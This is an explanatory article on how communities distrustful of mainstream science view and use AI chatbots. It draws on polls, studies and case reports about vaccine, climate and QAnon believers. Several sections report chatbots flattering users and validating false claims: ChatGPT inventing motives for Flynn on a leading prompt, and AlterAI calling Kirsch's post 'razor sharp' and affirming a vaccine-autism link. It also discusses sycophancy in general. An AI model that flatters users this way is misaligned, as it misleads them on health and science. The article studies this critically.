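# How communities distrustful of mainstream science perceive and use AI assistants

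## Distrust of science and how a chatbot comes to its answers

AI assistants, or chatbots, are programs built on large language models that answer questions in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are among the best known. People ask them questions they once would have taken to a search engine or a doctor. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, found in 2026 that 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Some potential users reject the answers that doctors, climate scientists or governments give to their questions. They include opponents of vaccination, people who doubt that humans are warming the climate, followers of QAnon and much of the audience for alternative medicine. The answers these people get from a chatbot, and whether they believe them, depend on exactly what they distrust and how the program generates its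 answers.

### What distrust is

People distrust science when they believe they cannot rely on scientific institutions, or the official bodies that speak for them, in some field. A distrustful community shares this belief and the sources and claims that support it. Its members may doubt scientists' ability or their motives. The study *There is not one public* grouped Americans by how credible they find scientists, and the most sceptical group gave scientists low marks for competence, integrity and goodwill.

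Few people reject science in every field. *How to distinguish climate sceptics, antivaxxers, and persistent sceptics* (Clulow and Reiner, 2024) reports a February 2021 survey of about 2,000 adults in each of eight countries. In the United States, 14% said climate change posed no threat to their country, and 10% said they would definitely refuse a COVID-19 vaccine. Across all eight countries, only 1.4% gave both answers. Distrust of scientists predicted scepticism on one issue fairly well, but it was a weaker predictor of scepticism on both. The few people who were sceptical on both issues tended to distrust social institutions of every kind.

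Distrust of science differs from scepticism, which scientists routinely apply to one another's work. A sceptic can usually say what evidence would settle a question, while distrust tends to extend to whoever produces the evidence. *The Social Bifurcation of Reality*, a study of how people on both sides argue over contested science, uses the label "science-distrusting" to keep the two apart. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* draws a similar line between healthy doubt about new or shaky findings and denial, which it defines as "the dismissal of well-established scientific evidence". Critics of science have sometimes been right. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* notes that lobotomy earned a Nobel Prize, and that doctors at first resisted diagnosing women and children with the disease later named AIDS.

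Ignorance does not fully explain distrust either. The deficit model holds that people mistrust science because they know too little about it, so teaching them more should end their mistrust. Süerdem, Zdravkov and Ivanov (2026), in *Beyond deficit and coexistence*, tested a more complex explanation using survey answers from 35,075 people across Europe, scoring scientific knowledge, conspiratorial reasoning and mistrust separately. Knowledge was related to mistrust partly through conspiratorial reasoning, the habit of seeing hidden agendas behind events, and the strength of that link varied with religiosity and with how closely people followed science. Their knowledge score was not very reliable, so the size of any effect is uncertain. They also cite work from Japan and Taiwan in which people who knew more science were more likely to take up pseudoscientific practices. *People with more extreme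 attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* reports that many people with negative views of science think they understand it well, so teaching them basic facts is unlikely to change their views.

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret plot of powerful actors. Someone who believes one about the Kennedy assassination may still trust her doctor. People can also distrust doctors for reasons that involve no plot, such as thinking medicine is careless or arrogant. Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to explain events by secret plots. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) introduced a widely used questionnaire to measure it. Respondents rate the likelihood of five statements from 0 to 10, none of which names a particular event. Mild suspicion is normal. English-language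 respondents gave an average of 8.0 to the statement that many very important things happen of which the public never hears, and 4.7 to the statement that seemingly unconnected events often result from secret activities.

Psychologists ask such general questions because belief in a particular theory reflects other things besides a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. A person who thinks an election was stolen may be conspiracy-minded, or may just support the loser. The general questionnaires have the same problem, though less severely. Smallpage, Jensen and Askew (2026), in *The common factor of conspiracy mentality*, compared four of them and found that all four mostly measure one trait, but that one of them, the General Measure of Conspiracism, also picked up partisan views on vaccines, COVID-19 and climate change. A finding about "conspiracy-minded" users of AI can therefore depend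 on which questionnaire the researchers used.

### The communities

Vaccine opponents believe that some or all vaccines do more harm than good, and often that manufacturers and health agencies hide the harm. Climate sceptics deny that the world is warming, that humans are the cause, or that the damage will be serious. Much of the appeal of alternative medicine is its association with nature, and *I trust my immunity more than your vaccines* found that a bias toward whatever seems natural strongly predicted questionable health behaviour during the pandemic. QAnon grew out of anonymous posts, begun in 2017, claiming that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a cabal of powerful child abusers. Flat-earthers believe that the Earth is a plane and that space agencies fake the pictures. Amateur theorists outside academia, who have worked out their own physics or mathematics, differ from these groups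 because they usually admire science, but they distrust the journals and professors who ignore them.

Belonging to such a group seems to change what people do. Trauthig, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The future of conspiracy theory scholarship*, describe interviews and fieldwork with people who make conspiracy videos for YouTube. Finding fellow believers turned them from viewers into producers. This kind of evidence comes from observing small numbers of people closely. The large surveys sample individuals, and a respondent who doubts vaccines may never have joined any group.

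### Two hard cases

A definition of conspiracy theory has to account for plots that turn out to be real. One of the five statements in the 2013 questionnaire was that government agencies closely monitor all citizens. English-language respondents gave it 3.9 out of 10, the lowest score of the five, in results that Bruder and colleagues published on 30 April 2013. Five weeks later, newspapers began to print documents that the contractor Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. They showed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. The director of national intelligence had told the Senate in March that the agency did not knowingly do this. The documents did not prove that agencies closely monitored everyone, but what they showed was much closer to the questionnaire's statement than to the director's denial.

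Trauthig and colleagues define conspiracy theories as false claims and call the true ones conspiracies. Nobody can apply this definition until the facts are known, and a chatbot has to answer before then. Bruder and colleagues gave their respondents a neutral definition, which leaves open whether the plot is real. It works better here, although they went too far in adding that people usually cannot decide which explanation is true, since the evidence does settle some questions, such as the shape of the Earth. Under the neutral definition, calling something a conspiracy theory does not mean it is false, so anyone who says a particular theory is false needs to give evidence.

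Distrust can be reasonable by the same standard. Between 1932 and 1972, the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis, deceived them about their condition and withheld treatment. Süerdem and colleagues accept that mistrust caused by exclusion or institutional failure may be justified, but add that this does not justify every claim people base on it.

The word "distrust" has also become harder to apply in the United States since February 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary. PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* calls him a former anti-vaccine activist. The post put him in charge of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which issues vaccine advice, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the CDC cut the number of diseases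 on the routine childhood schedule from 17 to 11, KFF (2026) reports. In March, a federal judge blocked key parts of Kennedy's vaccine policy, including the new childhood recommendations, according to Axios (2026). The White House tried again in August with an executive order. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) predicted little immediate effect, since courts had stopped similar moves and a growing number of states were setting their own policies. Etzel's *RFK Jr. blames Biden administration for loss of measles elimination status* (2026) reports that Kennedy, still in office in December, blamed the previous administration for the country's loss of that status, which applies to countries where measles no longer spreads continuously.

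Public trust fell in both parties as these events unfolded. In 2020, according to KFF, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC on the coronavirus. Republicans' trust fell first, during the pandemic. Democrats' trust in the agency's vaccine information was still 88% in September 2023 but had dropped to 55% by January 2026. *One Year In* (2026), a second poll, by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found a far steeper fall among Democrats.

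| Poll | What respondents trust the CDC for | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, January 2026 | Reliable vaccine information | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| KFF, mid-2026 | Reliable health information | 51% | 58% | 49% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, spring 2025 | Health recommendations | 77% | 92% | 63% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, spring 2026 | Health recommendations | 50% | 34% | 67% |

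Both organisations find that about half the public trusts the agency in 2026, but they differ on how that trust divides by party. The wording of their questions may explain the difference, since a Democrat could believe the CDC's count of measles cases while rejecting advice issued under Kennedy. For the FDA, KFF found hardly any party gap in mid-2026 (52% of Democrats, 56% of Republicans, 51% overall). In the same poll, 64% of Republicans trusted Kennedy on health and only 49% trusted the CDC, which he oversees, so at least 15% of Republicans trusted him but not the agency. Among all adults, 86% trusted their own doctors.

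People who distrust the CDC now include both lifelong opponents of vaccines and paediatricians who think that politics has captured the agency. In a poll reported by Axios, 35% of Americans had more confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics, the doctors' professional body, than in the CDC, and 8% had more confidence in the CDC. Support for Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement is also a poor sign of distrust in science, since KFF found that 77% of its supporters were confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe for children. To find out whether someone distrusts mainstream science, one now has to ask about a scientific claim rather than an agency.

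### Why the beliefs last

Researchers offer two rival accounts of why people hold on to beliefs that the evidence contradicts. The older one is that these beliefs meet psychological and social needs. *The usual suspects* treats psychological motives and styles of thinking as predictors of belief in both familiar and COVID-19 conspiracy theories. *Emotional pathways linking relative deprivation experiences to conspiracy beliefs* pools eight studies on the feeling of getting less than one deserves. Other researchers stress the need for certainty and control, or the fellowship and recognition that the video-makers found. If this account is right, counterevidence would have little effect, since a believer who gives up the theory also loses the benefits it gave her. Clulow and Reiner cite earlier research in which information alone did little to change minds on climate or vaccines.

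On the other account, most believers have never heard a good answer to their own reasons. This is narrower than the deficit model, because they lack a reply to a specific argument rather than general schooling. A father worried about one ingredient in one vaccine gets no answer from a poster that calls vaccines safe. Polling gives this account some support. When KFF asks about false or unproven health claims, at least half the public usually answers "probably true" or "probably false", a group KFF calls the "malleable middle". But these polls cover the general public, and committed believers may differ. The needs account also has a weakness, since Süerdem and colleagues note that reviews of many studies find only weak or inconsistent links between conspiracy belief and stable personality traits.

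The accounts disagree about what happens when a believer gets a detailed, patient rebuttal of the specific points that persuaded her. Language models made it possible to give such rebuttals to thousands of people, which is one reason for the experiments in which an AI argues against a participant's theory. These experiments commonly measure belief on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and it is easy to confuse a change in points with a percentage change. If someone rates the claim that NASA staged the moon landings at 80 before a conversation and 65 after it, her rating has fallen by 15 points, or about 19 per cent.

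### How a chatbot forms an answer

When a user asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, the answer depends on text that a company gathered long before, such as web pages, books, journal articles and forum posts. Training has the model predict the next word in a passage, then adjusts its billions of internal numbers to make the right word more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It tends to answer "no" because the text it learned from mostly does, not because it holds a list of checked facts. The choice of text can make the model favour one side, for example if the company filters out sites it considers unreliable or gives encyclopaedias extra weight. Plenty of writing by vaccine opponents still gets in, which is why a model can argue their case fluently on request.

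Left at that stage, the model might follow the question with five more questions, as a web page would. So the company trains it further on sample conversations. Then people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The company also writes rules, on medical advice or political controversy for instance, and trains the model to follow them. The views of the raters and rule-writers can bias the answers. So can people's liking for being told they are right, which rewards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. KFF reports that a United Nations scientific panel warned in 2026 that highly agreeable systems can validate a user's beliefs whether or not they are accurate. If the user opposes vaccines, the rules may push the model towards the medical consensus while sycophancy pushes it towards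 agreeing with the user.

The next influence on a chatbot's answers is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. An operator can change the model's answers within minutes, without retraining it, by adding one sentence instructing it to treat official health sources with suspicion. This makes the system prompt the easiest place to introduce a deliberate bias. Makers of chatbots meant to support a community's views can start with somebody else's model and shape its answers through the system prompt.

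Many assistants also search the open web or a collection of documents the operator has chosen, and add the passages they find to the model's input. The answer then tends to follow those passages closely, so any slant in the search results or the collection carries over. In early 2026, a parent who asked which vaccines a baby needs could have got different answers from an assistant that fetched the CDC's new schedule and one that fetched the paediatricians' advice.

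The model then generates its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, selecting each from a range of likely continuations. The selection is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers on different days. The user's wording also affects the answer because it is part of the text the model is continuing, so "Why do vaccines cause autism?" can lead to a different answer than "Do vaccines cause autism?" An outsider who finds a political or ideological slant in the answer usually cannot tell from the answer alone which of these steps caused it.

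## Whether people who distrust institutions trust AI

Someone who thinks the CDC lies about vaccines has little reason to believe a CDC leaflet. A chatbot learned from a great deal of official and scientific writing, so it may give her much the same information, but without the CDC's name on it. Her reaction depends partly on what she thinks a chatbot is. A machine has no career, party or research grant to protect, so people who suspect experts of having an agenda might find it easier to believe. But some of the richest companies in the world make the leading chatbots, so people who distrust the powerful might distrust chatbots too.

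### A neutral machine or a powerful company

Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that a computer is more objective than a person doing the same job. People picture the computer following rules, without emotions or interests, so they accept its output without much checking. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, draw on this idea to argue that a chatbot could deliver unwelcome news to people who would not accept it from a journalist. However, people sometimes judge a human scientist more objective than a chatbot giving the same information. The heuristic is also unreliable for language models, because their makers choose the training text, the rules and often the system prompt.

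Research on how conspiracy-minded people judge human sources gives reason to expect them to be suspicious of AI. Roland Imhoff, Pia Lamberty and Olivier Klein asked people in the United States and Germany how much they believed accounts of the two world wars from different kinds of author. Dolan (2018), in *People with a conspiracy mentality show less of a bias*, reports that the work consisted of a survey of 275 people followed by three experiments with 884 more. People low in conspiracy mentality found a professional historian much more credible than an amateur, while people high in it rated the two about the same. The researchers' paper, *Using Power as a Negative Cue*, found that powerful sources lost credibility as conspiracy mentality rose.

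That title suggests that believers prefer the amateur, as Imhoff had predicted. But Imhoff told Dolan that the data showed something else: "they just ignore source characteristics." If believers counted power against every source, they would trust ChatGPT less because it comes from OpenAI. If they ignore status, their trust in a chatbot would not depend on the company behind it or on the universities and agencies it quotes. They would judge an answer by what it says, which favours a chatbot that agrees with them. This is an extrapolation, since participants in these experiments rated historians, not machines.

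### Trust in science and trust in AI

In a German telephone survey of 1,037 people in August 2023, general trust in science strongly predicted trust in "programs such as ChatGPT" as a source of information about science. This is the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of scientists drove people towards AI. Schäfer, Kremer and colleagues, who report the survey in *Trust in science, trust in ChatGPT?*, also found that Germans were rather sceptical of the programs overall. The question's wording may explain some of the link, because people who think scientists are wrong have little use for a tool that repeats what scientists say. Chatbots were also still new to people, as ChatGPT had launched only nine months earlier.

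*Ties of Trust* (2025) similarly reports that participants who trusted university and government scientists more were less likely to think that AI is dangerous (a correlation of −0.54, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation) or that it spies on people (−0.46).

ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* describes a study in which Americans' media habits predicted their views of climate science and of science in general much better than their views of AI. Political ideology, usually a strong predictor of support for science funding, had no significant relationship with support for AI research. Americans who reject climate science did not yet have an obvious partisan position on AI to adopt. However, the study asked about the scientists who build AI, and people can distrust those scientists but still trust a chatbot's answers.

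Many people who distrust institutions apparently do trust AI. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) reports on the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, which is run worldwide every two months. In it, 58% of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and people tended to trust the tools while distrusting the companies that build them. Many people have little trust in elected representatives to begin with, and the 58% includes people with every attitude to science. Still, the result weakens the assumption that people who distrust a company must also distrust its product.

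*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that participants trusted generative AI more after a single conversation with it. Their trust rose more if the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory (0.52 points on a scale from 1 to 7) than if it had argued against one (0.37). *Just the Facts* (2026) found that debunking dialogues work better on people who trust AI more.

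### A chatbot that offered both sides

Dubey and colleagues tested how conspiracy believers would respond to a chatbot that gave them news they might not like. Their program, Infobot, was much simpler than ChatGPT. It showed eight headlines about climate change and displayed a short summary of each article a participant clicked on. Four articles took the mainstream view, two alleged a secret plot, and two objected to climate alarmism. Participants had to open at least four articles. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on several scales, including how much they trusted it, their general attitude to it, and whether they would use something like it again.

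The first study drew on an American survey panel and kept only people who scored at either extreme of a questionnaire about conspiracy theories in general. Believers trusted the chatbot more, although the researchers had predicted they would trust it less. However, the two groups held similar views on whether humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the believers. For the second study, the researchers therefore chose people by their answers to four statements about climate conspiracy theories, such as that human-caused climate change is a hoax.

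| Group | People | Trust | Attitude | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, high general conspiracy belief | 84 | 5.48 | 5.98 | 5.86 |
| Study 1, low general conspiracy belief | 93 | 4.39 | 4.55 | 4.05 |
| Study 2, high climate conspiracy belief | 23 | 5.54 | 6.25 | 6.09 |
| Study 2, low climate conspiracy belief | 35 | 4.54 | 5.19 | 4.91 |

Believers gave higher ratings than the others on all three measures in both studies. Age might explain part of the gap in the first study, where about half of the believers but only 17% of the others were between 26 and 40. It cannot easily explain the gap in the second study, where the believers were, if anything, slightly older, though that result is based on only 23 people.

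It is less clear what the believers liked. Before they started, participants in the first study read that news chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items". Nobody saw the same eight articles on an ordinary web page or from a human editor, so the believers may have liked the balance rather than the chatbot. Dubey and colleagues suggest that such people feel the mainstream media exclude their views on climate, and might value any source that includes them. Readers who accept climate science may well give a lower rating to a news service that offers them hoax stories, which would widen the gap between the groups just as higher ratings from believers would.

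People who trusted the chatbot did not necessarily read the articles it offered closely. In the first study, believers spent less time than the other participants on three of the four mainstream articles, averaging 13 seconds on one of them compared with 30 for the others. They also hurried through one of the alternative articles, so impatience with the opposing side may be only part of the reason. A technical fault prevented the researchers from comparing reading times for individual articles in the second study.

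Dubey objects to the design. Scientists do not seriously dispute that humans are changing the climate, so a chatbot that gives the two sides equal space makes false claims seem more credible than they are. Dubey says in Dolan (2026), *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, that "'balance' on issues like climate change is not a neutral act in itself". The defence is that believers might otherwise see no mainstream articles at all. In the first study, believers opened 184 mainstream articles and 153 alternative ones. In the second, participants as a whole opened more alternative articles (305) than mainstream ones (252), which weakens this defence.

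A chatbot that offered seven mainstream articles and one dissenting one would represent the science better. It is unknown whether believers would still rate it nearly 6 out of 7, and Dubey and colleagues propose testing how much unwelcome news users will accept. Their results are even weaker evidence of how believers would respond to an assistant that states flatly that a theory is false, because Infobot never took a position and its users chose what to read.

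### Conspiracy theories about AI

AI is also the subject of conspiracy theories. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) divides these into theories that powerful people use AI to watch and control citizens, and theories that AI itself is trying to control humanity. The researchers wrote five statements of each kind and asked 300 people how much they agreed with them. The more people agreed with one kind, the more they tended to agree with the other (a correlation of 0.78), so the researchers treated the two as a single belief. Average agreement was 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 7, somewhat below the midpoint.

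The participants who thought AI could operate without human help were more inclined to believe in such plots, while those who thought its interests matched those of humans were less inclined. Their suspicion had no clear relationship with how intelligent they thought AI was or how easy they thought its decisions were to understand. Zhao and colleagues then tested autonomy and shared interests in experiments, using imaginary AI systems for shopping and banking. Greater autonomy and less concern for the user's interests both raised conspiracy beliefs. The researchers repeated the shopping experiment with 400 people in the United States and 397 in China.

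Given these results, companies probably could not calm suspicion just by explaining how a model reaches its answers. A chatbot that seems to be on the user's side might do better. If so, a sycophantic chatbot could attract less suspicion than a candid one, even though the candid one serves its user better. The experiments did not use real chatbots, so this is a guess.

Questionnaires about AI plots have difficulty distinguishing conspiracy believers from people with informed concerns, as did the 2013 questionnaire that asked about government monitoring shortly before Snowden's disclosures. One statement that Zhao and colleagues used was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly, infringing their privacy rights. Some people would agree because they see plots everywhere, and others because they have read about facial recognition or the trade in personal data.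 *Dark Future* introduces another questionnaire for conspiracy beliefs about AI, and anyone who uses it will need to tell the two groups apart.

In The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories* (2026), the psychologist and management scholar Benjamin Dow tries to distinguish reasonable suspicion of AI companies from conspiracy theory. Dow considers it reasonable to suspect that the companies withhold information or act in their own interest. Believing that they are building AI to destroy jobs, so that citizens come to depend on a basic income from the state, goes much further. Dow also cites Donald Trump, who dismissed fears of AI escaping human control as a "hoax" and blamed attempts to limit the technology and its data centres on a "sick conspiracy" helpful to China. People inclined to believe in conspiracies can therefore find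 theories about both AI and its critics.

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who believed conspiracy theories about a technology were less willing to accept it. They knew of only one previous study that had compared conspiracy mentality with attitudes to AI. Suspicious people may still use chatbots, just as many people who believe their phones listen to them still carry one. A user might distrust OpenAI with her personal data, or share the common complaint that mainstream assistants lean left, and still ask ChatGPT about a rash.

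### Vaccine doubts among people who ask AI about health

In a KFF poll of 2,480 US adults between 7 and 31 May 2026, 20% said they used AI tools or chatbots at least weekly for health information and advice, up from 13% two years earlier, while 41% said they never did, according to the questionnaire results. KFF also asked respondents about four false claims, including that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism in children. Among weekly users of AI for health, 35% said this claim was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of people who never used AI for health.

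The gap was wider for social media, where 37% of weekly users leaned towards the autism claim, compared with 16% of people who never used it for health information. KFF's *Poll* (2026), the news release on the results, also reports that 39% of adults without a doctor or other health provider they trusted to answer their questions leaned towards the claim, compared with 24% of those who had one. The differences remained significant after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education, partisanship and insurance status.

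These controls make it unlikely that the AI gap exists only because, for example, AI users are younger. But the link is less consistent for AI than for social media. People who used social media weekly for health were more likely to lean towards all four false claims. For AI, KFF reports a link with the claims about measles vaccines and the claim that mRNA vaccines alter DNA, but not with the claim that COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus did. These people are also mostly unsure rather than committed opponents of vaccines. Fewer than one adult in ten called any of the four claims definitely true, and only 8% leaned towards all four.

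The percentages describe how many AI users doubt vaccines. KFF's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many doubters use AI. About 26% of all adults lean towards the autism claim. Of these, about 27% use AI weekly for health, compared with 18% of other adults, and about 31% never use it, compared with 45%. So doubters do not avoid chatbots, at least for health questions, though most are not weekly users.

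One explanation for the link is that chatbots mislead people. They might give false answers, or tell a parent who has already made up her mind what she wants to hear. KFF found no notable change in views of the autism claim while weekly use of AI rose by half, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation. If chatbots caused the whole gap, each new weekly user would have become 15 percentage points more likely to lean towards the claim. Because an additional 7% of the public used them weekly, belief would have risen by only about one percentage point overall, too little to notice in a poll with a margin of error of three points.

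Doubt may instead come first and lead people to use AI. A mother who no longer believes her paediatrician still has questions, and she can ask a chatbot at any hour without meeting impatience. Undecided parents have more reason to look things up than those content with the official schedule, and 45% of the parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended vaccine gave mixed, uncertain answers to KFF's four claims. The reasons people give for using AI support this explanation only modestly. In a separate KFF poll of 1,343 adults in early 2026, 65% of those who had used AI for health said a major reason was to get information or support quickly, and 36% said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Only 18% said a major reason was that they found the information as reliable as a health provider's. KFF did not list distrust of doctors as a possible reason,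 so some respondents may have had that reason but been unable to report it.

Lack of medical care could also lead people both to use AI and to believe the false claims. In the same KFF poll, 18% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment (38% among users under 30), and 19% said a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider. People in this position have nobody to ask when they hear that a vaccine is dangerous, whether or not they distrust medicine. Social media is another possible explanation. If many weekly AI users also get health advice from TikTok or Facebook, they may have picked up the autism claim there. KFF does not list social media use or having a trusted provider among its controls, so its analysis cannot rule out either explanation.

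KFF found that 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly felt able to tell true from false information in its answers, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or not at all. In March, KFF reported that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it to be reliable on health, compared with 18% of those who had not. People who trust chatbots may be more likely to use them, or using them may build trust, and a single poll cannot show which came first.

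To learn whether distrust leads people to chatbots or chatbots make people distrustful, researchers could survey the same people several times over a year or two and see whether their doubts about vaccines came before or after they started using chatbots. An experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could recruit people who never use AI for health, encourage a randomly chosen half to ask a chatbot their health questions for several months, and then compare the two halves' beliefs about vaccines. They would also need to record whether each person had a trusted doctor and how much health advice they took from social media. Volunteers could share their chat histories, which would show whether the chatbot had endorsed the claim that vaccines cause autism, corrected it, or never been asked about vaccines.

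## What distrustful communities use chatbots for

Most conversations with chatbots are private, so the public record mainly shows what people do with the answers. Members of distrustful communities post a chatbot's agreement as expert evidence for their views. They have chatbots draft papers, posts and replies to critics. They argue with a chatbot until it concedes a point, then publish the concession. On the social network X, where Grok answers in public, users also ask it to judge their disputes.

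Nearly all the evidence, except on refereeing, comes from journalists and critics of these communities. They pick striking cases, which show that people do these things but not how many do. Researchers have studied very large numbers of requests to Grok on X, but those requests come from X users in general.

### Agreement posted as proof

Daily Dot's *QAnon believers blown away by ChatGPT ‘proof’ conspiracy is real* (2024) describes how members of The Great Awakening, a QAnon message board, used ChatGPT in October 2024 to try to explain a remark by Michael Flynn. Flynn, a former national security adviser to Trump and a hero of the movement, had called QAnon "total nonsense" in a private phone call in 2021.

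One member wanted ChatGPT to explain what part Flynn's rejection of QAnon might have in "asymmetric psychological warfare". This question treated the denouncement as a move in a secret war and left ChatGPT to work out what it achieved. The first of ChatGPT's eight points was that the denouncement gave Flynn "plausible deniability", so he could go on helping the movement's "digital soldiers" without attracting legal or media scrutiny.

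Other members took this list of motives, which the chatbot had been asked to imagine, as an account of Flynn's real ones. One called it the most sensible explanation they had ever seen, "perfectly reasonable and devoid of MSM talking points" (MSM means mainstream media). Another said they had been angry with Flynn but now believed that "he was doing what was necessary".

Then someone put the same question to Grok. Its answer also linked the denial to psychological warfare, but suggested that QAnon might be part of an operation "to sow discord or mislead the public" and that Flynn might be trying to counter it. Grok's answer was closer to the truth about QAnon, but neither chatbot had access to Flynn's private thoughts. The board preferred ChatGPT's version. One member explained that ChatGPT "shows it for how I assume all of us think it is being used".

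### Why a prompted answer is weak evidence

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines how far the observation should change anyone's mind, and a ratio of one means it shouldn't change anyone's mind at all.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a board member thinks there is a 10% chance that Flynn's denial was a ruse. ChatGPT, asked that leading question, would produce a persuasive list of motives 95% of the time if the denial was a ruse and 90% of the time if it was sincere. The odds of a ruse start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 95/90 raises the member's confidence to about 10.5%. Even that small increase overstates the list's value as evidence, because ChatGPT would have written much the same list either way.

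Asking a neutral question about a matter of public record can produce better evidence, because the model has learned from text relevant to the answer. But the user can undermine that evidence by asking repeatedly and posting only the reply they like. The table compares the three approaches, again using invented numbers and a starting confidence of 10%.

| How the user gets a "yes" to post | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence afterwards |
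|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a leading question once | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| Asks a neutral question once | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Asks a neutral question up to five times and posts any "yes" | 99% | 67% | 14% |

The last row assumes that the attempts are independent. If the claim is false, the chance that none of five answers is "yes" is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one "yes" is about 67%. Someone who sees only the posted screenshot cannot tell whether it shows the first attempt or the fifth, and often cannot see how the user worded the question.

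A vaccine opponent could fairly object that this argument also applies to chatbot answers that favor vaccines. A mainstream chatbot trained on a great deal of official writing would describe vaccines as safe even if the officials were wrong, so its answer that vaccines don't cause autism adds little to the studies behind it. But a reader can look up those studies, see how many children they followed and check whether anyone has repeated them. A reader can test an answer that supports the vaccine opponent in the same way. Any good argument or real source in it deserves attention whoever produced it, but its appearance in a chatbot's answer adds very little support.

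### Steve Kirsch and the vaccine schedule

Steve Kirsch, a technology entrepreneur who became a prominent anti-vaccine campaigner, has used chatbots in this way for several years. Vaxopedia's *Misinformation About Vaccines and Autism Using AI* (2024) discusses how he got a chatbot to say that vaccines cause autism, although chatbots normally said the opposite. In May 2025, he announced a new way to judge a vaccine's safety from people's year of birth, month of vaccination and week of death, and reported that "Grok can't find any holes in the method" (Kirsch, 2025). Grok's failure to find flaws would be useful evidence for the method only if Grok usually found flaws in bad methods when their inventors asked about them.

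In April 2026, Kirsch put an argument about vaccine safety to AlterAI, a chatbot popular with vaccine opponents. He had challenged America's paediatricians to inject themselves with the CDC's entire childhood vaccine schedule in one sitting, and argued that none would because "they know it isn't safe". David Gorski, a cancer surgeon and longtime critic of the anti-vaccine movement, quotes both sides at length in Science-Based Medicine.

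AlterAI's reply began by calling the text "a powerful post" and its reasoning "razor sharp". According to the reply, nobody had ever tested the whole schedule in a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the vaccines. Kirsch published highlights of the reply and wrote that it "supports my point that there is absolutely no excuse" for doctors not to volunteer.

Gorski does not dispute that nobody has run such a trial. He answers that it would be unethical, because children in the comparison group would go without vaccines known to work, and that decades of population studies and safety monitoring have examined the schedule in other ways. The lack of a trial is also not evidence of what paediatricians privately believe, which was the subject of Kirsch's original claim. Kirsch's challenge would not test the schedule either. Gorski compares it to swallowing a ten-day course of antibiotics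 at once, which could make someone ill even if the course is safe as prescribed.

AlterAI would probably have agreed without much prompting. When Gorski asked it whether vaccines cause autism, it replied that there was "compelling biological and epidemiological evidence" that they can. In December 2025, though, when Kirsch used it to argue about COVID-19 vaccines, it conceded that "genocide" might not be technically precise, then compared the harm to a crime against humanity.

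Kirsch posted the challenge on 1 April, and Gorski, a hostile source, considered whether it was a joke. He decided it was not, since Kirsch was still defending it the next day. Gorski calls the general habit an "appeal to AI".

Chatbots can also agree with Kirsch's critics. Frank Visser, a Dutch writer, shares the byline with Grok on *Do Vaccines Really Cause Autism?*, an essay that aims to debunk two of Kirsch's papers. In *Query about Steve Kirsch and Chatbots, from AlterAI*, someone asks AlterAI whether Kirsch depends too much on chatbots. The reply calls this "a sharp question" and warns against relying on them too heavily.

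### Papers, theories and remedies

People also use chatbots to write for them. In *Stanford Medicine Professor Tried to Dismiss My COVID Vaccine Analysis* (2025), Kirsch recounts that he had ChatGPT write his response to a Stanford medical professor who had called him a con man. Campaigners who lack scientific training can now answer a specialist quickly and in the specialist's vocabulary. This can be a fair use of the tool, since using a machine to draft an argument doesn't make the argument worse.

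Using a chatbot becomes a problem when people cite its involvement as a reason to believe the result. *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis*, published on 21 March 2025 in the journal *Science of Climate Change*, attributed recent warming mainly to natural causes and listed "Grok 3 beta" as its lead author. Its human co-authors were Jonathan Cohler, David Legates, Franklin Soon and Willie Soon, an astrophysicist well known for rejecting mainstream climate science. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* reports that a blog post about the paper by Robert Malone, already known for false claims about vaccines, drew more than a million views. According to *Latest Use of AI* (2025), Malone argued that the paper showed "the climate scam is over".

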